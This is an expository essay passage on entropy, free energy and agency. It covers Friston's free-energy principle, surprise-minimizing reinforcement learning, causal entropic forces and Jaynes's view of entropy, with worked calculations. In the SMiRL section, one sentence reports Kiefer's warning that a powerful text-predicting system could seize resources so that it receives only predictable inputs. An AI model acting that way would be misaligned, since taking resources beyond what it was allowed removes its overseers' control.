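All three have low entropy, but only the birds depend on information to keep it low. The test can also give a negative result. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its information were scrambled.

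A simulated agent illustrates the calculation. Food is in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle knowing which one, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information about the food's location. The agent can eat from one place away, so to survive it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places, which is 1.37 bits. An agent that does not eat in time enters a "death" state with high entropy.

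#### The thermodynamic multiplier

The thermodynamic multiplier compares the benefit of information with the least work needed to acquire it. It is

(entropy after scrambling − actual entropy) ÷ mutual information,

where both entropies are those of the system at the later time, and the mutual information is what the system initially has about its environment. In the simulation, scrambling raises the agent's final entropy by 22.1 bits, so the multiplier is 22.1 ÷ 2.32, or about 9.5.

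One bit of information can give an agent enough free energy to remove far more than one bit of entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger with a million joules of free energy that is in one of two places, and an agent with time to visit only one. Knowing where the hamburger is takes one bit, and acquiring that bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work. Without it, the agent gets half a million fewer joules on average, which could have removed up to 1.7 × 10^26 bits of entropy.

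The energy requirements in these examples are theoretical minimums, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not claim that real systems use so little. The calculation also ignores the energy of any interaction between system and environment. The scientist still chooses what counts as the system, the time period and the measure of viability.

Viability is a careful version of the idea that agents resist decay. It compares a system with what would have happened to it otherwise, so a system can have high value of information even if its entropy never falls. It does not cover every goal, since a Pacific salmon that dies after spawning loses viability while doing what its behavior evolved to do. When the states are microstates, viability is directly relevant to heat and work. For coarser states, such as whole sets of chemical concentrations, Kolchinsky and Wolpert say the entropy inside each state must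 be added.

### Rovelli on choice and entropy growth

In *Agency in Physics* (2020), Rovelli argues that agents depend on the growth of entropy. An agent that picks one of N alternatives generates log₂ N bits of information, in the sense that an observer who could not predict the choice can now see it. Rovelli asks where this information comes from, and why agents can affect the future but not the past, although the basic laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions.

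He answers both questions with the second law and the fact that entropy was low in the past. A simple model shows how this could work.

1. The agent is a warm body. The world consists of N colder parts, all at the same temperature.
2. The two rarely interact. When they do, some heat Q passes from the agent to one of the parts.
3. That part stays warmer than the others for a while, so the interaction has singled out one of N alternatives.
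4. Entropy rises by Q/T_w − Q/T_a, where T_w is the temperature of the world and T_a that of the agent.
5. Rovelli requires this increase, converted to bits, to be larger than the log₂ N bits of information.

An agent at 310 K choosing among eight alternatives in a world at 290 K must release at least 1.3 × 10^-19 joules of heat. If the two temperatures are equal, the limit is zero bits and no choice is possible. Rovelli concludes that a world entirely at one temperature cannot contain agents or memories, and that "there is no reduction of entropy in choosing".

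The model does not distinguish agents from other warm objects. Heat from a hot stone satisfies all five steps, though the stone has no preference among the N parts. Rovelli uses "agent" broadly, and counts a meteorite that hits the Moon as an external agent. He also says that choices that follow from large-scale facts produce no entropy. A chess computer's move follows from its program, so in his account the choice itself produces none.

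Step 5 is the least secure, because Rovelli supports it mainly by saying that information must come from somewhere. Sliding a partition into a cylinder with one molecule also selects one of two alternatives, left or right. By Boltzmann's count, this lowers the molecule's entropy by k ln 2, because it has half as much room, but the laws of mechanics don't require a larger increase elsewhere at that moment. Whether step 5 holds hardly matters for human decisions, because a person's body produces far more entropy every second than step 5 would require for any choice.

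The choices Rovelli describes and the narrowing of outcomes concern different variables. A driver's choice among eight routes raises the uncertainty about the route from 0 to 3 bits for an observer who cannot predict it. If all eight routes lead to the same parking lot, the uncertainty about the destination stays at zero. Total thermodynamic entropy rises either way, because the driver's body and the car's engine give off heat.

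## Free energy in physics and in theories of the brain

The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in the 2000s, is probably the best-known theory that describes agents in terms of entropy. According to the principle, living things survive by keeping the entropy of their sensory states low, which they do by minimizing their "free energy". Friston took the name from physics, but his free energy is a property of beliefs and doesn't involve temperature. Confusing the two kinds of free energy makes it easy to conclude mistakenly that organisms resist the second law of thermodynamics.

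### Free energy in physics

Hermann von Helmholtz defined the free energy of a physical system as

F = E − TS,

where E is the system's energy, S its thermodynamic entropy and T the temperature of its surroundings. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, describe it as the largest amount of work that anyone can extract from a system at constant temperature and volume.

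If a system gives off heat and does no work, its surroundings gain −ΔE/T of entropy. Total entropy then changes by ΔS − ΔE/T, which equals −ΔF/T. Because total entropy cannot fall, the system's free energy cannot rise. A system that minimizes its Helmholtz free energy is therefore moving toward equilibrium, in accordance with the second law.

The glass of water that froze outdoors at −20 °C lost 83,500 joules of heat and 306 J/K of entropy, so its free energy fell by 83,500 − 253 × 306, or about 6,100 joules. Dividing that by 253 K gives the 24 J/K by which total entropy rose. The water's entropy fell, but a system's entropy can also rise as its free energy falls. *A thermoinformational formulation for the description of neuropsychological systems* (Domenikos and Leong, 2025) gives the example of salt dissolving.

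An organism that minimized its Helmholtz free energy would use up its fuel and cool to room temperature. Living things avoid this minimum by eating, so Schrödinger could have written about free energy instead of "negative entropy".

### Free energy of beliefs

Friston's quantity comes from statistics, where it helps people work out the probable causes of an observation. Its full name is variational free energy, and it is the sum of two terms:

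variational free energy = surprise + divergence.

Surprise is the surprisal of a sensation, the log of one over its probability. Divergence is the relative entropy between an organism's beliefs about the cause of the sensation and the true posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. Free energy is the sum of surprise and divergence. Since divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise.

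Suppose a mouse hears the bushes rustle. A cat visits the garden one night in 16 and always makes them rustle. On one in five of the other nights, the wind makes them rustle. The chance of a cat and a rustle is 1/16, and the chance of wind and a rustle is 3/16. A rustle therefore has a probability of 1/4 and a surprise of 2 bits. The correct belief after hearing one is that a cat is there with probability 1/4.

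| Mouse's belief in the cat | Surprise | Divergence | Free energy | "Energy" | Entropy of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 bits | 0.42 bits | 2.42 bits | 2.42 bits | 0 bits |
| 25% | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | 2 bits | 0.21 bits | 2.21 bits | 3.21 bits | 1 bit |
| 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |

The last two columns show a second way to calculate free energy, as "energy" minus entropy. The "energy" of a cause is the surprisal of that cause and the sensation occurring together, which is 4 bits for the cat and 2.42 bits for the wind. The table shows the average of these values, weighted by the mouse's beliefs.

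The mouse can lower its free energy through perception or action. Changing its belief to 25 percent lowers the free energy to 2 bits. Going somewhere quiet changes the sensation to silence, which has a surprise of 0.42 bits. Friston's theory of behavior, active inference, treats perception and action as ways to minimize free energy. Covering its ears would also give the mouse silence, so the theory must specify which sensations an organism should have. Active inference does this by assigning high probability to the sensations the organism needs, such as those of being fed and warm.

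### What the two quantities share

Gottwald and Braun show that the two formulas can be converted into each other by defining the energy of each possible cause from its probability. The mouse's two causes differ by 1.58 bits, which corresponds to an energy difference of 1.10 kT. At equilibrium, a physical system with two microstates that far apart in energy would be in the higher one a quarter of the time, which matches the probability of 1/4 that the mouse should give the cat.

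| | Helmholtz free energy | Variational free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy term | Average physical energy of a system | Average surprisal of a sensation together with its cause |
| Entropy term | Thermodynamic entropy of the system | Shannon entropy of beliefs about the cause |
| Temperature | That of the surroundings | None |
| Unit | Joules | Bits |
| Distribution at the minimum | Boltzmann distribution | Posterior from Bayes' rule |
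| Result of minimizing | Equilibrium | Beliefs that fit the evidence |

When a mouse weighs "cat" against "wind", the two possibilities do not differ in energy, and the mouse's beliefs have no temperature. Gottwald and Braun accept that one can always invent an energy and a temperature to make the formulas match, but object that this does not explain why those quantities should exist. They call variational and thermodynamic free energy "inherently distinct". In their view, variational free energy measures error, so finding the distribution that minimizes it is like finding the number that minimizes a squared error.

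*Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential* (2020) instead describes the free energies of physics, statistics and neuroscience as "mathematically equivalent". The equations do have the same form, but this does not imply that a fall in one quantity causes or requires a fall in the other. Domenikos and Leong describe variational free energy as a bound on how well a model explains its data, "not a thermodynamic potential".

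Domenikos and Leong recorded the brain waves of 36 mothers and their infants while the infants looked for a hidden toy, and calculated an "energy", "temperature" and "heat" from the recordings. Correct choices came from states with a lower "temperature". The "energy" of each state is the length of a vector of measurements, so none of these figures is in joules or kelvin. They present the framework as a description of particular data sets rather than a physical law of the brain.

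### From steady sensations to the second law

Friston's original argument for the principle has four steps.

1. An organism can survive only in a limited range of states, so its sensory states must also stay within a limited range. Their Shannon entropy, taken over a long time, must be low.
2. This entropy equals the long-run average of surprise.
3. The organism cannot calculate that average directly, but it can calculate its free energy, which is never less than its surprise.
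4. An organism that keeps its free energy low therefore keeps the entropy of its sensory states low.

All four steps concern Shannon entropy, but *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) adds that limiting sensory entropy lets organisms "resist the second law of thermodynamics—or more exactly the fluctuation theorem". Organisms obey the fluctuation theorem as fully as anything else does. The theorem makes the second law precise for small systems. Under it, the odds that a process produces an amount of entropy ΔS rather than destroying the same amount are e^(ΔS/k) to one, where ΔS is the total, including entropy that leaves as heat. A resting person produces about 0.36 J/K every second, so the odds for each second are e^(2.6 × 10^22) to one.

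Low sensory entropy does not imply low thermodynamic entropy. A thermometer in a sealed box of gas at equilibrium shows the same reading indefinitely, so its readings have an entropy of zero bits, while the gas is at its highest possible thermodynamic entropy. A person who shivers to keep a steady body temperature also produces more entropy than one who does not need to shiver.

Some recent work still treats Shannon entropy and thermodynamic entropy as the same thing. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) states that the distribution of an organism's sensory states must have low entropy and then, "in other words", that living systems resist the second law, unlike every other self-organizing system "from snowflakes to solar systems". But snowflakes and the Sun also pass entropy to their surroundings, so passing on entropy cannot be what sets living things apart.

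#### The principle turned around

Friston conceded in 2013 that the original argument, that systems must minimize free energy in order to exist, was somewhat tautological. He reversed it, arguing that any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy. The system needs stable long-run statistics and a "Markov blanket", a boundary whose states contain all the information the inside and outside carry about each other. A cell membrane is an example. In Friston's view, a candle flame has no Markov blanket because gas molecules constantly stream through its surface.

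To illustrate the idea, Friston simulated 128 particles that attract, repel and influence one another. He took the eight most interconnected particles as the inside of a cell-like structure and the particles linked to them as its boundary. Activity on the inside predicted the motion of five of the 82 outside particles better than it predicted any outside particle's motion in a time-reversed control. The structure fell apart when he stopped the inside or boundary particles from influencing their neighbors. These results show that the inside carries information about the outside and helps hold the structure together. They concern correlations and shapes rather than heat.

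In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call the principle "(almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action in mechanics, which helps to simulate a particular throw of a ball but does not tell anyone how to throw one. They write that the free energy principle, as mathematics, is not falsifiable, though specific models built on it are. Its basic equations apply equally to steady states with high and low entropy. They assume low entropy only later, to describe biological systems, so the mathematics does not prove that organisms resist disorder.

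### How one theory can minimize and maximize entropy

Friston's 2013 article describes free energy minimization as both limiting entropy and maximizing it. The two descriptions are consistent because they refer to different distributions.

The theory limits the entropy of sensory states over time. The mouse hears a rustle on a quarter of its nights in the garden, so its sensations there have an entropy of 0.81 bits per night. In a silent burrow, their entropy would be zero.

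The entropy that the theory maximizes is that of beliefs at one moment. Because free energy equals "energy" minus entropy, a more uncertain belief has lower free energy if the energy term is the same. A mouse that was sure the wind caused a rustle lowers its free energy by assigning a 25 percent chance to a cat, which raises the entropy of its belief from 0 to 0.81 bits. The energy term limits this effect. Assigning a 50 percent chance to a cat would raise the entropy to 1 bit, but that belief fits the evidence less well and has a higher free energy.

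*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which defends and extends the theory, treats the free-energy principle and maximum entropy under constraints as dual descriptions. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, goes further. He holds that motivation in living things is constrained entropy maximization, and he reads this as a claim about physical hardware as well as about an information-theoretic objective. On this view, simulated agents on digital computers have no real motivation, because the random motion in their hardware does not drive what they do. The mouse's calculation gives the same result in neurons, on a chip or on paper, so the mathematics alone does not support this reading. Kiefer's conclusion depends on a separate argument about what counts as a living agent.

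### Disputes about active inference

Gottwald and Braun also criticize how active inference selects actions. To calculate free energy, the theory needs a single function that combines the agent's model of the world with the outcomes it prefers. They find that this combination does not follow from first principles, and that different versions of it behave very differently even in a simple grid world. In the most popular version, the function changes as the agent adjusts its beliefs. Perception and action then effectively minimize two different free energies, although the theory's appeal was that they would minimize the same one.

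In some versions, the agent also tries to match a preferred distribution of outcomes instead of getting the best outcome as often as possible. As in Wentworth's example with three outcomes, it then has to accept worse outcomes part of the time, so minimizing this kind of free energy can make the world less predictable.

Biehl and colleagues have challenged the general principle that systems minimize surprise. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, reply that the criticism applies to an early formulation. Their discussion centers on "solenoidal" flow, in which a system circulates among equally probable states, like a walker circling a hill at constant height. It also distinguishes exact from approximate Bayesian inference. The dispute is about when a system can be described as making inferences, so its outcome would not change how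 organisms affect total entropy.

### Agents that minimize surprise

In *SMiRL* (2019), Berseth, Geng and colleagues turned the idea of keeping sensations predictable into an objective for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. A designer normally decides what earns a reward, but in this method the reward depends only on how familiar a state is.

1. The program keeps a statistical model of the states it has visited so far in the current episode.
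2. Each new state earns the log of its probability under that model.
3. The program adds the state to the model, which makes similar states more probable.

Suppose that six of the first eight states were A and two were B. Another A gives a reward of log₂(3/4), or about −0.42, and another B gives log₂(1/4), or −2. The program gets the most reward by making the states it visits repetitive, which lowers their Shannon entropy.

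In Tetris, where a player fits falling blocks into complete rows, the program learned near-perfect play, matching a program that Berseth and colleagues had trained on the game's own reward. It also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom and to keep a simulated humanoid robot from falling off a cliff or a pedestal. Programs that seek novelty did worse at these tasks. In Tetris, they kept creating new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows.

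The method works only where disorder arises on its own. The table shows the difference in estimated entropy between the visited states and those visited by a program acting at random.

| Game | Surprise-minimizing program | Novelty-seeking program |
|---|---|---|
| Doom (one scenario) | −43.1 | −0.3 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | +1.5 |
| Gravitar | −26.5 | +30.8 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | +17.2 |
| River Raid | +5.8 | −5.5 |

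In Doom and Tetris, random play produces about as much variety as seeking novelty does, so a program needs skill to keep things predictable. In Berzerk, random play is almost as predictable as the surprise-minimizing program's play, so the program has little disorder to counteract. For this reason, Berseth and colleagues expected surprise minimization to do poorly on most Atari games.

They also found that avoiding surprise sometimes requires seeking it first. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the best strategy was to search for a door to a safe room, even though the search was surprising. The program learned to do this only with an added bonus for exploring. On a moving treadmill, a bonus for novelty likewise produced a better walking gait. The two rewards are compatible because the novelty bonus is based on everything the program has ever seen, while the surprise penalty is based only on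 the current episode.

Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that the program's behavior depends strongly on which features of the world its states include. The designer can also choose the goal through the starting data. When Berseth and colleagues filled the initial model with a checkerboard pattern, the program arranged Tetris blocks into a checkerboard. Kiefer warns that a powerful text-predicting system could in theory take control of resources so that it receives only easily predictable inputs.

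This objective does not involve thermodynamic entropy. A nearly empty Tetris board and a full one are both patterns in computer memory, and the chip gives off heat while computing either.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed the opposite objective, which is to maximize the entropy of the future. Consider all the paths that a system could take from its present state over a time τ. The causal path entropy, S_c, is the Gibbs formula applied to the probabilities of those paths instead of the probabilities of microstates. The proposed force pushes the system toward states from which this entropy is higher:

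force = T_c × (rate at which S_c increases with position).

The "causal path temperature" T_c sets the strength of the force, and τ sets how far ahead it looks.

For example, suppose a token in a corridor of five cells moves one cell left or right at random at each step, except that from an end cell it can only move inward. From the middle cell, the token has four equally likely two-step paths, so the path entropy is 2 bits. The path entropy is 1.5 bits from the cells next to the ends and 1 bit from the end cells. The force therefore pushes the token toward the middle.

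Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems.

- A particle in a box moved to the center.
- A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole up and kept it balanced.
- A disc that was too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which released a third disc from inside.
- Two discs in separate compartments pulled on the two ends of a string together, which brought an object within reach.

They described the last two as tool use and social cooperation, and suggested a "potentially general thermodynamic model of adaptive behavior". Inside Science quoted Simon DeDeo, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, calling the paper "provocative" and "not science as usual".

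The path entropy is a Shannon entropy multiplied by k, and T_c is not the temperature of anything. Interesting behavior appeared only when kT_c was larger than the typical energy of the system, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. Raising a one-meter, 100-gram pole from hanging to upright takes about 1 joule, so T_c would have to be above 7 × 10^22 kelvin. The simulated surroundings have a separate, ordinary temperature. No such force acts naturally on a real cart and pole, so a motor would have to apply it, and something would have to calculate it. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents might do this by sampling possible futures from a learned model. The proposal is then a rule for choosing actions. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) presents it in a way close to this, as an assertion about our knowledge of a system's future path.

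#### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013) argued in *Comment* that the formula does not produce the reported behavior. If random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same entropy to the path wherever the system is. The path entropy is then the same from every starting state, so the force is zero.

In the corridor, for example, suppose that a token nudged against the end wall bounces and stays in its cell. Every cell then has two possible next steps, so the path entropy is 2 bits everywhere and nothing pushes the token toward the middle. Kappen noted that collisions with walls are elastic in this way in all four simulations. If the walls absorbed particles, the entropy would depend on position, but the behavior would then come entirely from the walls. The same is true in the equations of Friston and colleagues, where the entropy of paths depends only on the strength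 of random fluctuations.

Kappen allowed that the force might not be zero if some of the system's variables are hidden. That might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but it would not explain the particle in a box or the balanced pole. He also showed that path entropy becomes infinite as the time steps shrink to zero. Measuring the paths against a reference set of paths avoids this, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one. Like optimization power, the corrected quantity depends on the choice of reference measure.

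In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, Canessa (2013) called the claim that adaptive behavior maximizes the diversity of future paths "only partially true". *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) still uses the idea, with simulated agents that estimate the path entropy around them and move toward higher values.

### Why opposite objectives can look equally purposeful

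Surprise minimization and causal entropic forces have opposite signs, but they apply to different variables. Surprise minimization narrows the range of states an agent visits, while a causal entropic force widens the range of futures open to it. A balanced pole satisfies both, because it stays at nearly the same angle while a small push can send it in any direction. A low stack in Tetris also satisfies both, because the board looks much the same from one moment to the next and the player has many places to put the next block. A full board satisfies neither, because it is unfamiliar and leaves no moves.

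Empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that result, contains both signs in one formula. Kiefer writes it as

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A),

where S is the resulting state and A the action. For the robot arm with eight reliable placements, the first term is 3 bits and the second is zero. If the arm shakes so much that the block lands at random, both terms are 3 bits and empowerment is zero. For an arm that is stuck, both terms are zero, and so is its empowerment. Control requires a wide range of possible outcomes and a narrow result for each action. *The Computational Theory of Intelligence* (2014) even presents entropy minimization as a route to a result similar to Wissner-Gross's.

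In both approaches, the agent's behavior depends heavily on its surroundings. An agent that does nothing fares badly among cliffs, falling blocks and enemies, so almost any objective that favors lasting stability or a wide choice of moves leads to balancing, dodging and clearing rows. These skills are also useful for many other goals, which makes the behavior look purposeful. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent that does have goals tends to increase its own future options, and to reduce those of its competitors, because this helps it reach whatever it values.

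However, neither objective ranks outcomes. A causal entropic force that worked as described would swing a cart's pole upright even if the cart's owner wanted the pole to hang still.

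## Whether one notion of entropy can cover both

Anyone who calls the move from improbable outcomes to the second law a confusion is assuming that Shannon entropy and thermodynamic entropy are different quantities. Jaynes thought they were the same. If he was right, people who say that an optimizer lowers entropy may be using one general concept rather than confusing two.

### Thermodynamics as inference

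In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed treating statistical mechanics as a form of statistical inference rather than as a physical theory. On this view, the probabilities describe what someone knows about a system. The best probabilities are those with the largest Shannon entropy among all that fit the known facts, because any others would assume something the person does not know.

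If all anyone knows about a loaded die is that its rolls average 4.5, the distribution with the largest Shannon entropy makes each face 1.45 times as likely as the next lower face, from 5 percent for a one to 35 percent for a six. Maximizing entropy in the same way for a physical system whose average energy is known gives the Boltzmann distribution, with energy in place of the number of spots. Thermodynamic entropy is then the Shannon entropy of a system's microstate for someone who knows only its large-scale properties.

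This makes every thermodynamic entropy a Shannon entropy, but not the reverse. The die's roll has a Shannon entropy of 2.33 bits, but the method assigns it no temperature or heat.

Altair's *Introduction to abstract entropy* goes further and defines the entropy of a state as the number of bits needed to distinguish it from the other possible states. This definition does not involve heat, energy, space or even probability, so it covers gases, Rubik's Cubes and computer files, but it depends on a scheme for describing states. In the game Guess Who?, a player can identify one of 16 cards with four yes-or-no questions, so each card has 4 bits of entropy. Labeling the cards with the shortest strings of zeros and ones takes only 2.4 bits on average, because whoever receives a label can see where it ends. Altair counts both as types of entropy.

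He adds that some version of the second law is relevant to any system with rules for moving between states. That holds only if the rules never merge states, which is true of the laws of physics but isn't required by the definition of entropy. Flint's program for finding the square root of two does merge states, so it lowers the entropy of its guess without raising entropy elsewhere.

### Two kinds of argon

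Mixing half a mole each of two gaseous isotopes raises entropy by about 6 J/K, or one bit per atom. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) imagined two kinds of argon that nobody can yet tell apart, because they differ only in that the second dissolves in "whifnium", an undiscovered element. Today's chemists would say that mixing them leaves the entropy unchanged, and every measurement they could make would be consistent with that.

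After the discovery of whifnium, someone can use it to make a piston that lets the second kind of argon through and blocks the first. As the first kind expands, it pushes the piston and does up to 864 joules of work at 300 K, using heat drawn from the surroundings. A second piston, made of an element with the opposite property, yields up to another 864. The total, 1,729 joules, is the temperature times the 5.76 J/K of entropy that the chemists used to leave out.

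A chemist who has never heard of whifnium would see 1,729 joules of heat turned completely into work, with the argon at the same temperature and pressure before and after. This would look like a violation of the second law. To the person with the pistons, the argon's entropy rose by exactly as much as the entropy of the surroundings fell.

Jaynes concluded that entropy is a property of a class of microstates, not of a single one. Two experimenters can therefore assign different entropies to a gas in the same microstate without either being wrong. His 1965 paper had already described the phase volume W as a measure of both an experimenter's ignorance of the true microstate and their lack of control over it. Pistons that are permeable to only one of two gases change both, so an experimenter who has them assigns a different entropy and can extract additional work.

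### The fully known glass of water

Yudkowsky applied this view to an extreme case, in which someone learns the exact position and velocity of every molecule in a glass of hot water and so has no uncertainty about its microstate. He argued that, quantum mechanics aside, the water has really become colder in the thermodynamic sense, because that person can now extract electricity from it and leave an ice cube.

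The part about electricity is right. According to standard tables, 250 grams of water at 90 °C has an entropy of about 1,177 J/K, so a record of its microstate takes about 1.23 × 10^26 bits.

- Without the record, an ideal engine can get 7,600 joules of work out of the water as it cools to room temperature.
- With the record, the limit is about 352,500 joules. Most of that is heat from the kitchen, which the water turns into work in the way the molecule in Szilard's engine does.
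- Clearing the record afterward, at 20 °C, takes at least 344,900 joules.

The difference between the last two figures is 7,600 joules, so the knowledge yields no net work over a full cycle. Before the owner clears the record, though, all 177,700 joules released by cooling the water to 0 °C and freezing it could be extracted as electricity.

The word "colder" conflicts with the ordinary meaning of temperature, in which two objects have the same temperature if no net heat flows between them when they touch. A thermometer works by reaching that point. It has no record of the molecules, so it reads 90 °C whatever the owner knows about them.

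Knowing the water's microstate does not make it cold under the formal definition of temperature either. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use the standard definition, in which 1/T is the rate at which entropy rises with energy. This gives 363 K for somebody who knows only the water's energy and volume. For somebody who knows the microstate, the entropy is zero at any energy, so 1/T is zero and the water has no finite temperature. Ebtekar and Hutter call a store of energy with this property a "work reservoir". Water whose microstate is known is more like a raised weight or a charged battery, which has a lot of usable energy, than like ice.

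Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised the same problem. One asked whether a finger in the water would still get burned. Yudkowsky replied that someone who knew every molecule's motion could choose a moment when the ones near the finger were slow, though they would probably have to wait until after protons had decayed. The reader answered that a thermometer left in the water for a while would still read hot. Another reader proposed calling the water "potentially colder" until someone used the knowledge.

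Yudkowsky defended his usage with the example of a spinning iron flywheel. Its atoms move fast, but nobody calls that motion heat, because people know how to get it back as work. A commenter objected that temperature is still objective, since objects in thermal contact end up at the same one. Yudkowsky's test was based on available work and the commenter's on the flow of heat. Both tests give the same answer for a glass of water that nobody has special knowledge of, so people never had to choose between them in ordinary language.

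One commenter gave a better description, which includes the observer and doesn't require saying that the water has cooled. When somebody learns the water's microstate, the water's own entropy stays the same, but the water and the observer now share information, like Maxwell's demon and a gas it has measured.

### Whose knowledge counts

If entropy measures ignorance, it seems to depend on whose ignorance is measured. The philosopher Kenneth Denbigh warned in 1985 that this view would tend to undermine the objectivity of science, Quanta Magazine reports. Yudkowsky accepted that entropy is a property of the observer, but compared it to a lottery player's ignorance of next week's numbers, which the player cannot wish away.

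Jaynes gave a similar answer. He wrote that the number of fish a person catches is an objective fact, and that it also depends on what that person knows about fish.

A system's entropy is defined only once an observer chooses a set of variables to describe the system, but after that it is a matter of fact. In Jaynes's example, one laboratory describes a crystal of Rochelle salt by temperature and pressure, and another describes it by temperature, strain and electric polarization. The two laboratories get different entropy functions, but anyone who repeats either laboratory's experiments gets the same function that laboratory did.

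The ten gas particles in a box show how much the choice matters. Suppose five are in each half. Someone who can only count the particles on the left has 252 possible arrangements to consider, or 8.0 bits of entropy. Someone who can only tell whether that number is odd or even has 512, or 9 bits, and someone who can see where each particle is has only one, or 0 bits. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and colleagues have defined a measure called observational entropy, which depends on the properties a given observer can distinguish and treats all microstates that look the same to that observer as equally likely.

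The second law then needs a more careful statement. In Jaynes's version, nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating only the variables that define it. Someone who controls an extra variable can always seem to break the law, as the owner of the pistons does.

In a spin echo experiment, a radio pulse aligns atomic nuclei, which then drift out of step until their magnetism cancels out. A second pulse makes them drift back into step, and a strong magnetic signal reappears, apparently from nothing. Jaynes called this a gross violation of any second law that does not mention the sample's history. The order had persisted in variables that a magnetometer does not measure.

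This reply would make the law impossible to refute if every apparent violation were taken as proof that somebody had overlooked a variable. Jaynes did advise experimenters to look for the missing variable before announcing a violation. His advice leaves the law open to refutation only because experimenters must find the variable and show that it accounts for the work, as the argon's two components do.

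### Where the energy comes from

Another objection, which a commenter also put to Yudkowsky, is that statistical mechanics rests on energy, and information theory has nothing like it. Attard (2024), in *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy*, gives the objection a mathematical form. Attard assigns each microstate a weight, defines thermodynamic entropy as k times the log of the total weight, and shows that Shannon's formula gives a different number:

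Shannon entropy (times k) = thermodynamic entropy − average entropy of a microstate.

In the system with two microstates, one at zero energy and one at kT, the weights are 1 and 0.368. Multiplying the natural log of their sum by k gives 0.313k. The average microstate entropy is −0.269k, and subtracting it from 0.313k gives a Shannon term of 0.582k.

But 0.582k is the entropy that Clausius's method gives for this system. Attard's 0.313k is the system's entropy plus the entropy change it causes in its surroundings. This sum equals minus the system's free energy divided by T. In his worked example, a gas of quantum particles, Shannon's formula likewise gives the entropy of the gas and leaves out that of the surrounding reservoir. So the calculation does not show that the two entropies differ for a system in equilibrium, but it does support his other point, that the second law gives no reason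 to expect the Shannon entropy of one part to rise. Attard adds that messages do not become more random as they go along, and that the uncertainty in his own paper is about the same at the end as at the beginning.

Shannon entropy doesn't include energy, so Jaynes treats energy as one of the known facts. His method is the same for the die and the gas, but applying it to the gas requires facts from physics, namely the list of microstates, their energies and the rule that two different microstates never evolve into the same one.

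### The entropy of a single state

Jaynes's entropy depends on which variables the observer uses, and Gibbs's requires a probability distribution, which Goldstein and colleagues object that no individual gas has. Algorithmic entropy avoids both problems because it is the length of the shortest computer program that describes one particular state. A memory holding a million zeros has very low algorithmic entropy, since "print a million zeros" is a short program. A memory holding the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has an algorithmic entropy of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results would describe it.

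In 1982, Bennett proposed using the length of a system's shortest description as its physical entropy. Zurek later defined a system's entropy as the length of the shortest description of what an observer has measured, plus the Shannon entropy of what remains unknown. Suppose a memory has 1000 unknown bits and an observer reads 300 of them. If these look random, the total stays at 300 + 700 = 1000. If all 300 are zeros, their description is only a few bits long and the total falls to a little over 700. The observer could use this reduction of nearly 300 bits to extract work.

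Ebtekar and Hutter prefer a version by the computer scientist Peter Gács that does not depend on anyone's measurements. It divides phase space into cells and gives each cell x the entropy

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the cell, and π(x) is its phase volume. If the cells are ordinary macrostates, a few thousand bits are enough to write down the temperature, pressure and so on, and nearly all of S(x) is Boltzmann's entropy in bits. If the cells are tiny and of equal size, the second term is a constant that one can set to zero, and S(x) is simply the length of the program. For nearly all states of a gas in equilibrium, the two give about the same number.

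Algorithmic entropy differs from Gibbs's entropy in unusual cases. Suppose a robot secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Gibbs's formula, applied to both possibilities, implies that the robot can do about half a charge of work. The algorithmic entropy of the actual state correctly implies that the robot can do either a full charge of work or none, depending on the toss.

Algorithmic entropy can also account for an observer's knowledge. The glass of water has an algorithmic entropy of about 1.23 × 10^26 bits whether or not anyone knows its microstate. But the program needed to output the microstate can be very short if it can read a record of it. Ebtekar and Hutter treat this conditional length as the entropy from the observer's point of view.

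#### A second law for programs

The matching second law starts from the fact that a short, reversible, deterministic rule hardly changes algorithmic entropy. If the rule turns state x into state y, then a program for y plus an instruction to run the rule backward is a program for x. Likewise, a program for x plus the rule is a program for y. The algorithmic entropies of x and y can therefore differ by at most about the length of the rule.

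Entropy rises when the evolution is effectively random, as it is when someone tracks only which cell a system is in and not where in the cell. Each coin toss's worth of randomness can add a bit. Large falls are very unlikely, because simple states are rare: fewer than 2^m states have programs shorter than m bits. Ebtekar and Hutter prove that, with probability greater than 1 − δ, the entropy falls over any stretch of time by less than

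K(duration) + log₂(1/δ),

apart from a small constant. The duration matters because a machine that runs through an enormous cycle does return to its simple starting state, but only at a moment that takes many bits to specify. Any duration up to the age of the universe, counted in the smallest units physicists use, takes at most about 219 bits. Allowing for an exception with probability 2^-1000 adds another 1000. Together they come to 1.2 × 10^-20 J/K.

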